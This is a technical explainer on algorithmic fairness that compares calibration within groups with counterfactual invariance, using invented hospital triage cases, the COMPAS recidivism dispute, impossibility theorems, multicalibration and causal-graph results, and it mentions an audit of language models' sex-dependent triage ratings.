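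Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a model that predicts the true risk given a person's features and group is calibrated within groups in any population. The model is counterfactually invariant only if people with the same features have the same true risk in every group.

In the example so far, no woman shares a score with any man, so there is no calibration gap to compute. Adding patients with moderate symptoms, whose true risk is 0.2 for women and 0.3 for men, creates a shared score. Women with moderate symptoms and men with mild ones now both get a score of 0.2, and the hospital admits 20% of each. The calibration gap at that score is zero, but editing the sex still changes every patient's score.

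Genetic disease provides a real example. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, imagine a company that predicts people's risk of genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews, so an accurate prediction may change when someone edits the customer's ancestry. They argue that the company should not lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to make the groups look alike. (Whether a model may fairly use a group label as evidence is a separate question from whether its scores are calibrated.)

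### Case 2: sex predicts the outcome and the model ignores it

The model in the last column of the table is invariant because it doesn't use the patient's sex, but it isn't calibrated within each sex. Of the patients with a score of 0.15, the hospital admits 10% of the women and 20% of the men, so the score is 0.05 too high for women and 0.05 too low for men. The same errors occur at 0.55, so the calibration gap is 0.1 at both scores, more than three times the limit in the triage audit. An auditor who didn't separate the sexes would see nothing wrong, since the hospital admits 15% of all patients who score 0.15 and 55% of those who score 0.55.

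No conversion table could close the calibration gap, because women and men with the same score have different admission rates.

The COMPAS reoffending scores show the same pattern. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. But *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that at a score of 7, the rates for white and black defendants were 60% and 61%. A score can therefore be calibrated for one group label and badly miscalibrated for another.

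Corbett-Davies and Goel call the COMPAS scores gender-neutral, but the 2017 paper lists sex among the tool's inputs. The example is therefore better evidence of miscalibration than of invariance. Some judges reportedly discount women's scores mentally, and Kleinberg and colleagues warned about the incentive to do so. Wisconsin instead uses separate risk tools for women and men.

### Case 3: sex predicts nothing, but the model reads symptoms only for men

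In this hospital, women and men with the same symptoms have the same risk. There are three equally common kinds of symptom. The model scores each man at his true risk and every woman at 0.4, the average risk for all women. The hospital reserves a bed for anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| Symptoms | True risk, both sexes | Score for men | Score for women | Who gets a reserved bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
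| Mild | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Nobody |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Nobody |
| Severe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Men only |

Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men in each row. All 300 women have a score of 0.4, and the hospital admits 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 of them, or 40%. The men's scores equal their true risks. The model is therefore calibrated in both groups. Women and men share only the score 0.4, and the hospital admits 40% of each group at that score, so the calibration gap is zero.

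But every patient with severe symptoms who is described as a man would lose the reserved bed if described as a woman. The decisions differ in a third of all counterfactual pairs, always to the woman's disadvantage. Sixty of the 100 women with severe symptoms will need a bed, and the hospital has not reserved one for any of them.

The average score doesn't reveal this bias either, because the label "woman" lowers the score by 0.2 for a patient with severe symptoms and raises it by the same amount for a patient with mild symptoms. The direction of the bias depends on the cut-off as well as the model. If the hospital moved its cut-off to 0.3, the same model would favour women, because women with mild symptoms would get a reserved bed and men with mild symptoms would not.

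Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants before trial, however dangerous they are. In their example, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The official's algorithm uses prior arrests to give black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The official then detains everyone who scores above 30%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but only black defendants are detained.

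Scores like these are called coarsened because they merge people who could be distinguished using the available information. Coarsening moves everyone in a group to the group's average, which can help or harm them depending on which side of the cut-off the average falls. It kept the white defendants out of detention and left the women with severe symptoms without beds.

Coarsened scores remain calibrated within a group if everyone in a bin gets that bin's outcome rate as their score, whatever rule sorts the members into bins. Members with score r come only from bins where the outcome rate is r, so their combined rate is also r. This holds even if each group has its own sorting rule. A model can even put a whole group into one bin, and Liu and colleagues call the resulting score "pathological" because it is calibrated but useless for telling members of the group apart.

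Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no organisation that had deliberately left out relevant information, but they point out that an oversight can have similar effects. They also show that deliberate manipulation could be hard to detect. Someone could add random noise to one group's true risks and then refit the scores to the outcomes. The new scores would be calibrated and would cluster around the group's average, as would scores fitted in good faith to noisy data. An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes can't tell the two cases apart, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm itself.

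### Case 4: sex predicts nothing and the model reads everyone's symptoms

If the model in case 3 also gave women their true risks, it would have both properties. Women and men with severe symptoms would all score 0.6, and the hospital would admit 60% of each group. If severe symptoms were more common among men, more men would score 0.6, but the admission rate at that score would not change.

A model that scores every woman in case 3 at 0.2 below her true risk fits the remaining cell of the table. It gives women with severe symptoms the same score, 0.4, as men with moderate symptoms, but the hospital admits 60% of those women and 40% of those men.

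| | Counterfactually invariant | Not invariant |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated within groups** | Case 4: true risk, and sex predicts nothing | Case 1: true risk, and sex predicts the outcome. Case 3: coarsened scores for women |
| **Not calibrated within groups** | Case 2: sex predicts the outcome but the model ignores it | True risk minus 0.2 for every woman |

DeepSeek's results belong in the upper right cell, which contains two very different models. In case 1 the flips reflect a real difference in admission rates, while in case 3 they come from information the model did not use. An auditor who knows only that a model passes one test and fails the other cannot tell which case applies.

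The upper left cell doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse black applicants and bases its scores only on zip code. White and black applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live where defaults are common. Applicants with the same score therefore default at similar rates whatever their race, and editing the race on an application doesn't change its score. The bank still turns away creditworthy people because it deliberately ignores their income and credit history. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

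### The condition for having both

Let s(x) be an invariant score, which depends on the symptoms x but not on the group label. It can be calibrated within groups only if it also meets the weaker condition, sufficiency, so that the label predicts nothing further among people who have the same score:

P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r), for every score r and every group a that has members with that score.

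If a score is calibrated within groups, the left-hand side equals r for every such group. The right-hand side is the outcome rate for everyone with score r, which is an average of the group rates weighted by group size. Since those rates all equal r, their average is also r, and the two sides are equal. Conversely, if the label predicts nothing further at any score, and a share r of all people with score r have the outcome, then the score is calibrated within groups.

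The proof doesn't use invariance, so the condition holds for every score that is calibrated within groups. Invariance matters because it limits how a model can meet the condition. The model in case 1 meets it by giving women and men different scores. An invariant model must give the same score to a woman and a man with the same symptoms. If their risks differ, the average risks of women and men with that score will also differ, unless other patients with the same score offset the difference.

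Such cancellation is possible. Keep the risks from case 1, but suppose that 50% of the women and 75% of the men have mild symptoms. The overall admission rates are then

women: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

men: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

A model that gives everyone 0.3 is invariant and calibrated within groups, even though sex predicts admission at both levels of severity. This is why the condition is about people with the same score rather than the same symptoms. But the model is useless for deciding who should be seen first, and if it gave mild and severe symptoms different scores, it would no longer be calibrated within groups.

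Even this crude solution fails with the original mix of patients, where half of each sex has mild symptoms. The hospital admits 30% of the women and 40% of the men, so no single score is right for both. Case 2 showed that separate scores for mild and severe symptoms also fail, so no model can have both properties for these patients.

### Why urgency levels complicate the condition

Unlike the model in case 4, which reports exact probabilities, a triage model reports levels. Merging probabilities into levels can break calibration even if the model does not use sex and estimates every patient's probability correctly.

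Suppose the case 4 model labels patients "urgent" if their risk is 0.4 or 0.6 and "not urgent" if it is 0.2, and that severe symptoms are more common among men. Of the women labelled urgent, three quarters have a risk of 0.4 and one quarter have a risk of 0.6. For men, the shares are reversed. The hospital admits 45% of the urgent women and 55% of the urgent men. The calibration gap is 0.1, although women and men with the same symptoms have the same risk and get the same label. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states more generally that applying a single cut-off to true probabilities usually produces categories whose outcome rates differ between groups.

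A model can also be calibrated within groups without being counterfactually invariant. Corbett-Davies and Goel use different cut-offs for two groups to construct low, medium and high risk categories, each with the same reoffending rate in both groups. The categories pass the calibration test, but some members of one group go to jail while equally risky members of the other go free.

The levels in the triage audit were broad. Gemini, for instance, assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1, so its level 2 mixed patients in immediate danger with others who were less ill. In a level that broad, the size of the calibration gap can't establish whether the model used the patient's sex or held women and men to the same standard.

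### Does training for accuracy produce both properties?

Training a model to predict outcomes accurately tends to make it calibrated within groups, but not invariant. Liu and colleagues compare a model's average squared error with that of the best possible score, the true risk given features and group. If the model's error is larger by an amount e, then

average miscalibration ≤ 4√e,

where miscalibration is the distance between a score and the outcome rate of the group members who have it. As e approaches zero, miscalibration must vanish as well.

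In case 2, every score is off by 0.05, so e is 0.05² = 0.0025. The bound on average miscalibration is 0.2, and the actual value is 0.05. The converse fails in case 3, where the scores are perfectly calibrated even though e is about 0.013, more than five times as large as in case 2.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on an American census dataset and on the Broward County records, without any fairness constraint. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for various groups, even when the model did not use the group attribute. Invariance has no similar guarantee, because a model that approaches the true risk will approach invariance only if the group label adds no information about risk beyond the other features. The theorem applies to language models only to the extent that their ratings are accurate probabilities, and nobody trained the models in the triage audit on that hospital's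 admissions.

### Would finer calibration resolve the conflict?

Case 3 passed the calibration test because the test pooled all women together. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter requirement called multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated, up to a small error α, within every subgroup in a specified collection. The subgroups can overlap and need not involve any protected attribute. The collection might contain every group defined by combining four recorded attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

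The third case resembles a motivating example in the paper, in which a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying, which harms the members who could repay. If the collection includes those members as a subgroup, the lender's scores won't be calibrated for that subgroup.

Their method for building a multicalibrated model looks for a subgroup whose scores are wrong, corrects them and repeats. Applied to case 3, it would work as follows:

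1. Women with severe symptoms have a score of 0.4 but an admission rate of 60%, so the method raises their score to 0.6.
2. Women with mild symptoms have a score of 0.4 but an admission rate of 20%, so the method lowers their score to 0.2.
3. No subgroup defined by sex and symptoms is now miscalibrated, so the method stops.

The result is the model from case 4, which is invariant. Each correction also made the model more accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show more generally that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy.

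The method would change nothing in case 1. Women with severe symptoms have a score of 0.5 and an admission rate of 50%, and the scores for the other subgroups are equally accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the true risk is multicalibrated for every possible collection of subgroups, so adding more subgroups could never expose a fault. In case 2, the method would destroy invariance. It would lower the women's scores from 0.15 and 0.55 to 0.1 and 0.5 and raise the men's to 0.2 and 0.6, producing the model from case 1.

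To see why, suppose the collection includes every set of patients who share both symptoms x and sex a. Everyone in such a set has the same score, f(x, a). Exact calibration within the set therefore requires

f(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The model must report the true risk, so it is invariant only if the true risk is the same for women and men with the same symptoms. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) describes a range of requirements, from calibration over the whole population, through calibration within groups, to calibration for each individual's features. Moving along this range brings a model closer to the true risk, whether or not that risk is invariant.

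Multicalibration makes a failed swap test easier to interpret. If each score lies within α of the true risk, editing the label changes the score by the real difference in risk, to within 2α. With α = 0.01, a swap would move the score by between 0.08 and 0.12 in case 1, and by at most 0.02 in case 3. Large score changes in such a model would therefore reflect real differences in the recorded outcome rather than coarsened scores, although the formal definition permits a small share of exceptions in each subgroup.

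This only works for subgroups that the data can identify. If the hospital's records omitted symptom severity, no procedure could find the women whom the model in case 3 failed. The subgroups must also be large enough to measure. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a bound on the number of examples their method needs. The bound grows slowly with the number of subgroups but steeply with precision, so that halving α multiplies it by about 45.

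Free text adds a further difficulty, because a subgroup may not match any recorded field. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026), which applies multicalibration to language models that grade answers, proves that a score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong for a group that the calibration method cannot identify from its numerical summary of the text. Giving the method the group label removes this source of error, but it also lets the corrected score depend on the label, which a swap test is designed to detect.

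## Does Chouldechova's impossibility theorem explain the disagreement?

Chouldechova's theorem does not explain DeepSeek's results, although Young and Matthews named the pattern after it. The theorem shows that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool whose "high risk" label is equally reliable in both groups must make errors at different rates in each. It does not involve editing a person's group label. The two cases seem similar because the theorem grew out of a dispute in which two sides tested one tool on the same people and disagreed about whether it was biased.

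### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the COMPAS tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted any score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
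| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool labels high risk. For black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool labels low risk, and it is higher for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

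Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed instead to the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. This was similar for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on the closely related ground that its scores were calibrated.

### Chouldechova's relation

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova showed that the numbers are tied together by a single equation. Let p be a group's base rate, and write PPV, FPR and FNR for the positive predictive value and the two error rates. Then

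FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from counting. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 defendants, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.3.

1. In the first group, 300 people reoffend. The tool catches 65% of them, which is 195.
2. Those 195 must make up 60% of everyone labelled high risk, so the tool also flags 130 people who don't reoffend.
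3. The group has 300 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 130/300, or about 0.43.
4. In the second group, 180 people reoffend and the tool catches 117. It therefore flags 78 of the 420 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.19.

The tool can lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.19 without changing its PPV, but only by missing 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. The second group's false positive rate can't be raised to 0.43 at this PPV, because it would reach only 0.29 even if the tool flagged every reoffender in that group.

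In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%). The theorem therefore explains why some imbalance had to exist, but not why it was so large. Moving the cut-off doesn't remove the imbalance. Chouldechova found large imbalances even at the higher cut-off preferred by critics who thought ProPublica's was too low.

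Chouldechova's equation concerns the predictive value above a cut-off, not calibration at each score. A calibrated score can have different predictive values in two groups if people above the cut-off tend to have higher scores in one group than in the other. A theorem about calibration itself therefore needs a different argument.

### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues considered calibration within groups alongside two conditions that generalise equal error rates to scores. The average score among people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who don't. They proved that all three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available features permit perfect prediction.

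The proof needs one equation per group. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Here x measures how far the scores overstate the risk of people without the outcome, and 1 − y measures how far they understate the risk of people with it. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the two errors must be equal. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, x must be three sevenths of 1 − y. The two groups can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

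Equal base rates make the combination possible but don't guarantee it. A model can achieve it by giving everyone the shared base rate as a score. In case 3 of the hospital examples, where the model used symptoms only for men, the base rate was 40% for both sexes and the scores were calibrated, but the average score among people who needed a bed was 0.47 for men and 0.40 for women.

The theorem can apply to urgency levels even though they are not probabilities. If the hospital admits women and men at the same rate at every level, replacing each level with that shared admission rate produces calibrated scores, to which the theorem applies. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on checklists of fairness criteria, lists several related results, including a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

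### Keeping calibration and one error rate

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed that a calibrated model can still equalise one kind of error across groups, or one weighted combination of the two kinds. Their method randomly selects some members of the group the model serves better and replaces their scores with that group's base rate.

The model in Case 1 gives each patient the true risk, which is 0.1 higher for men than for women with the same symptoms. Admitted men have an average score of 0.50 and admitted women 0.43, so the model understates the risk of admitted women more. To remove that difference, the hospital would have to give two thirds of its men a score of 0.4 whatever their symptoms. The scores would still be calibrated, and both averages would be 0.43. But among patients who don't need a bed, the gap between men's and women's average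 scores would grow from 0.09 to 0.13. The change also wouldn't bring the model closer to invariance, because editing a patient's sex would still change every score.

Pleiss and colleagues find this solution unsatisfactory because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and makes some individuals' scores depend on chance. They also prove that no calibrated model can match the groups on two different error measures unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In their experiments, the compromise did little harm on a heart disease dataset. On census data, it made the model understate women's and men's chances of a high income equally, but widened the gap in how much it overstated them. It was impossible on COMPAS, because matching the average score of black defendants who didn't reoffend would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than giving all of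 them the white base rate.

Yes-or-no decisions are less constrained than scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out which decisions can result from applying a cut-off to some calibrated score. In each group, the share of people who have the outcome must be at least the cut-off among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. These shares can differ between groups, so equal error rates are sometimes achievable.

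Return to the base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. The outcome rates among its flagged and unflagged members are then:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Not flagged | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Used as scores, these rates are calibrated within groups, and a cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the classifier with its equal error rates. The theorem for scores still holds, because people with the outcome have a higher average score in the group with the higher base rate. But the scores also depend on the group label. Moving a flagged person from the group with the higher base rate to the other would lower their score from 0.76 to 0.58, even if the decision stayed the same.

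### An accounting identity for the trade-off

An impossibility theorem rules out perfection without indicating how large the failures must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact equation for their total. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is globally calibrated, which means that among all people with score r, a share r have the outcome. The score need not be calibrated within each group. With A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, the identity is

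miscalibration + error imbalance = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)].

- **Miscalibration** starts from the difference between men's and women's outcome rates at each score. The identity adds these differences up, weighting each by the share of people who have that score and by q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of men among them. A score that only women receive has no weight.
- **Error imbalance** starts from the difference between men's and women's average scores among people with the same outcome. It uses the same kind of weights, with the outcome in place of the score.
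- **MSE** is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the score and the outcome.
- **The bracket** is the share of men among people with the outcome minus their share among people without it. It is zero exactly when base rates are equal.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". The two models from cases 1 and 2 illustrate how it works. Both score the same patients, but only one uses the patient's sex.

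| | Model that uses sex | Model that ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.1850 | 0.1875 |
| Difference in share of men | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Budget | 0.0203 | 0.0206 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Error imbalance | 0.0203 | −0.0044 |
| Flip rate when sex is edited | 100% | 0% |

The two models have almost the same budget, but for the model that uses sex, all of it is error imbalance. The model that ignores sex has miscalibration instead, and its error imbalance is slightly negative because women get higher scores than men with the same outcome. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so the total can be zero even when the individual terms are not. The flip rate is not part of the identity.

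The proof splits a covariance in three steps.

1. The covariance between outcome and sex measures how much more often men are admitted. Part of this difference remains among people with the same score, and that part is the miscalibration term. Global calibration makes the rest equal to the covariance between score and sex: Cov(Y, A) = miscalibration + Cov(R, A).
2. The covariance between score and sex splits in the same way. The part that remains among people with the same outcome is the error imbalance. The rest arises because scores and the share of men both vary with the outcome.
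3. Combining the two equations leaves miscalibration plus error imbalance on one side. On the other is the covariance between the average prediction error at each outcome and the share of men at that outcome. With only two possible outcomes, this reduces to the mean squared error times the bracket.

If both unfairness terms are zero, the product on the right is also zero, so either the error is zero or the base rates are equal. These are the exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found. The identity also shows that, for the same population, a more accurate model has less total unfairness if terms with opposite signs can cancel. This link depends on the outcome being yes-or-no. For outcomes with many values, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that is calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

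They tested the identity on four standard datasets: COMPAS, census incomes, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. As they gave four types of model more features, the mean squared error fell, and the measured total fell with it, close to the predicted line. This checks the estimates more than the theory, because an algebraic identity cannot fail when its assumptions hold.

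In a second, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied fairness methods from two widely used software libraries. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. When they penalised a model for unequal scores among COMPAS defendants who reoffended, the imbalance among those who didn't reoffend grew until it changed sign.

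### Why the theorems don't cover swaps

Every quantity in these results comes from three facts about each person: the score, the group label and the outcome. A swap test also requires the score that the same description would have received with another label. Two models can have the same three facts for every person and still produce different results in a swap test.

In a hypothetical hospital, each patient has a blood test and a heart tracing. Each result is abnormal in half of all patients, independently of the other result and of sex. The hospital admits 20% of patients with no abnormal results, 50% of those with one and 80% of those with two. Patients with an abnormal blood test therefore have a 65% chance of admission on average, and those with a normal blood test have a 35% chance. The same percentages apply to the tracing.

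One model scores everyone on the blood test alone, giving 0.65 or 0.35. Another uses the blood test for men and the tracing for women. Both models are calibrated within groups, and they have identical error rates, base rates and mean squared error. But editing a patient's sex never changes the first model's score, while it changes the second model's score for the half of patients whose two results disagree. No formula built from scores, labels and outcomes could distinguish these models, so none of the theorems can explain why one passes the swap test and the other fails. (The second model's flips go equally often in each direction.)

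The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to models that pass a swap test that edits only the group label. In their framework, the rule that assigns scores uses a person's features but not the group label, so changing only the label can't change the score. To cover models that use the label, they let the features reveal the group. The conflict between calibration and balanced errors is the same in both cases.

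### Base rates in the triage audit

The theorems also depend on unequal base rates, but calibration and invariance can disagree without them. In case 3, base rates are equal and the model is perfectly calibrated, yet the flips at the hospital's cut-off always go against women. Unequal base rates also don't guarantee a disagreement. In case 4, the model uses everyone's symptoms, and sex predicts nothing further. If severe symptoms are more common among men, the base rates differ and the theorem implies unequal errors, but the model is still both calibrated and invariant.

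In the triage audit, the base rates may have been equal by construction. It is unclear from the paper whether the calibration test included the swapped copies. If it did, every admission counted once for a woman and once for a man. Apart from the 22 patients without a pair, the two groups would then have had the same base rate, and the theorems would not have implied any conflict.

The accounting identity would in fact imply the reverse of a conflict. With equal base rates, the covariance between outcome and sex is zero, so the first step of the proof becomes

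miscalibration = −Cov(R, A).

Suppose each level is converted to the admission rate of everyone at that level. If the model gives women lower scores on average than men with the same outcomes, then women must, on average, have a higher admission rate than men with the same score. A net bias against women in the scores would therefore have to affect the calibration test result, even if only slightly.

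If the test used only the original descriptions, the base rates for women and men could differ. The theorem would then predict that DeepSeek made unequal errors in identifying which women and men the hospital would admit, but not how DeepSeek responds when the patient's sex in a description is changed. Chouldechova's equation connects error rates and predictive values only when they refer to the same outcome, so the audit's measure of unequal errors wouldn't test that prediction about errors. The measure compares the models with the nurses' urgency levels, while the calibration gap uses hospital admission.

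### How far the analogy holds

Young and Matthews write that they use "Chouldechova-style" to refer to a family of results, not to claim an exact match with the theorem. In that loose sense, the comparison is fair. Both COMPAS and DeepSeek did well on a test that compares people with the same score, but COMPAS did badly on a test that holds the outcome fixed, and DeepSeek did badly on one that holds the patient's description fixed. Good calibration doesn't rebut the evidence from the other test in either case.

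The theorem does not show that the disagreement was inevitable for DeepSeek. Given the base rates in Broward County, no imperfect tool could have had both equal predictive values and equal error rates, so anyone choosing a tool had to give up one of them. No such constraint is known to have applied to DeepSeek. Mistral assessed the same patients and also met the audit's calibration limit. It gave different answers in 12.7% of pairs, so it was not invariant either, but its flips did not clearly disadvantage women or men.

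The conflict between calibration and invariance was unavoidable for the patients in cases 1 and 2 because sex predicted admission among patients with the same symptoms. A difference in base rates does not show that sex predicts admission in this way, because it can come entirely from differences in symptoms that the model can read.

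## Under what causal assumptions must the two properties agree or conflict?

Whether a model can be both calibrated and invariant depends on why the group label and the outcome are related. Causal graphs describe such relationships, and researchers have used them to prove several theorems about which group-level test a fair model should pass.

Most of these theorems concern Kusner's counterfactual fairness, which lets other features change along with the group, whereas an auditor's swap changes only the group label. The two coincide if group membership affects nothing else in the record, which is the case in the hospital examples below unless otherwise noted.

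### Causal graphs and blocked paths

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Consider three nodes in a row:

severity → urgency level → waiting time.

A nurse sets each patient's level according to severity, and the level determines the wait. Severity and waiting time are related because an open path connects them. Holding the middle variable, the level, fixed blocks that path, so among patients at level 3, knowing the severity doesn't help predict the wait.

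The opposite happens where two arrows meet. Suppose a clinic accepts anyone who has an urgent referral or lives nearby:

urgent referral → accepted ← lives nearby.

In a town of 100 people, half have an urgent referral and half live nearby, and the two facts are unrelated. The clinic accepts the 75 people who have an urgent referral, live nearby, or both. Acceptance is a collider, a node where two arrows meet, so the path between referral and distance is blocked. Looking only at accepted patients opens the path and creates a relationship that doesn't exist in the town. All the accepted patients who live far away have an urgent referral, compared with half of those who live nearby. Colliders matter for audits because a dataset often contains only people who passed some kind of selection.

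### When does counterfactual fairness match calibration?

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out which group-level property corresponds to counterfactual fairness in a given graph. A counterfactually fair model can depend only on features that the group does not influence, here called the unaffected features. Under assumptions discussed below, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

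- demographic parity, meaning that every group gets the same distribution of scores, if and only if no open path connects the group to the unaffected features;
- error-rate balance, if and only if every path between the group and the unaffected features either is blocked by a variable other than the outcome or is open and passes through the outcome;
- calibration within groups (in the weaker sense of equal outcome rates at each score), if and only if every path between the group and the outcome either is blocked by a variable other than the unaffected features or is open and passes through them.

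Three invented hospitals illustrate the theorem. Each serves a town with 100 women and 100 men who have mild symptoms, and the same numbers with severe symptoms. Whatever their sex, 20% of people with mild symptoms and 60% of those with severe symptoms need a bed. The model rates severe symptoms "urgent" and mild ones "not urgent" and ignores sex, so it is invariant. The hospitals differ only in how their data arise:

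- Biased admissions: the hospital fails to admit a quarter of the women who need a bed.
- Lost records: the hospital loses the records of half the men it did not admit.
- Absent men: half the men with mild symptoms stay at home.

Each entry in the table gives the figure for women, then for men.

| | Share rated urgent | Share rated urgent, among admitted | Share rated urgent, among not admitted | Admission rate, urgent | Admission rate, not urgent |
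|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased admissions | 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% | 39% / 33% | 45% / 60% | 15% / 20% |
| Lost records | 50% / 57% | 75% / 75% | 33% / 33% | 60% / 75% | 20% / 33% |
| Absent men | 50% / 67% | 75% / 86% | 33% / 50% | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% |

The same invariant model has demographic parity in the first hospital, error-rate balance in the second and calibration in the third, and in each hospital it lacks the other two properties.

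The graph for the absent men is

sex → in the data ← symptoms → admission.

The path from sex to admission is open because the dataset includes only people who came to the hospital. But it passes through the symptoms, so among patients with the same symptoms, sex tells us nothing more about admission. Counterfactual fairness therefore matches calibration. The graph for biased admissions is

symptoms → need → admission ← sex.

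In this graph, sex directly affects the recorded outcome, even when symptoms are held fixed. To calibrate a model within each sex when it distinguishes mild from severe symptoms, the hospital would have to give women lower scores than men with the same symptoms, which would build the hospital's bias into the model. The triage audit also used admission as its outcome, but nobody has established which graph describes its data.

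Anthis and Veitch checked the theorem on census data with a simulated group and three kinds of bias added. They built a counterfactually fair model by predicting each person's outcome as a member of each group and averaging the two predictions, weighted by group size. For the patients in case 1, where sex predicted admission, this method would give scores of 0.15 and 0.55, the same as the model that ignored sex. On the census data, the fair model's calibration difference was 0.004 when the bias came from selection on features, 0.22 from selection on the outcome, and −0.82 from a mismeasured outcome. The researchers chose the causal graphs themselves, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't show which graph fits any real dataset.

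### The faithfulness assumption

The theorem relies on two main assumptions. The first is that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", which means that once a person's group and unaffected features are known, the rest of the record adds no information about the outcome. The second is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when blocked paths in the graph imply it, not because two effects cancel exactly.

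Without faithfulness, a model can be calibrated without being counterfactually fair, as in Case 3, where the model used symptoms only for men. Sex and admission were unrelated in that population, so with faithfulness the theorem would make calibration equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Yet the model was perfectly calibrated and scored women and men with the same symptoms differently. Its score depended on both sex and symptoms, which made it a collider. Comparing people with the same score would normally reveal a link between sex and admission, but none appeared because each score exactly matched the admission rate in both groups.

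Faithfulness is a much less safe assumption for a model fitted to outcomes than for a natural system, because exact cancellation is rare in nature but fitting tends to produce it. A small calibration gap is therefore weak evidence of counterfactual fairness, even in a graph where the theorem equates calibration with counterfactual fairness.

The reverse inference, from counterfactual fairness to calibration, also has a gap, because the proof treats the score as if it were the unaffected features themselves. This works for the absent men, whose ratings each correspond to one kind of symptom. It can fail when a rating combines patients with different risks, as in the earlier example where "urgent" covered risks of both 0.4 and 0.6.

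### Do the features cause the outcome, or the reverse?

In an earlier study of text, Veitch and colleagues showed that the statistical pattern that counterfactual invariance implies also depends on the direction of causation. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the outcome. When a model infers a film's star rating from a review, the outcome causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shaped the words.

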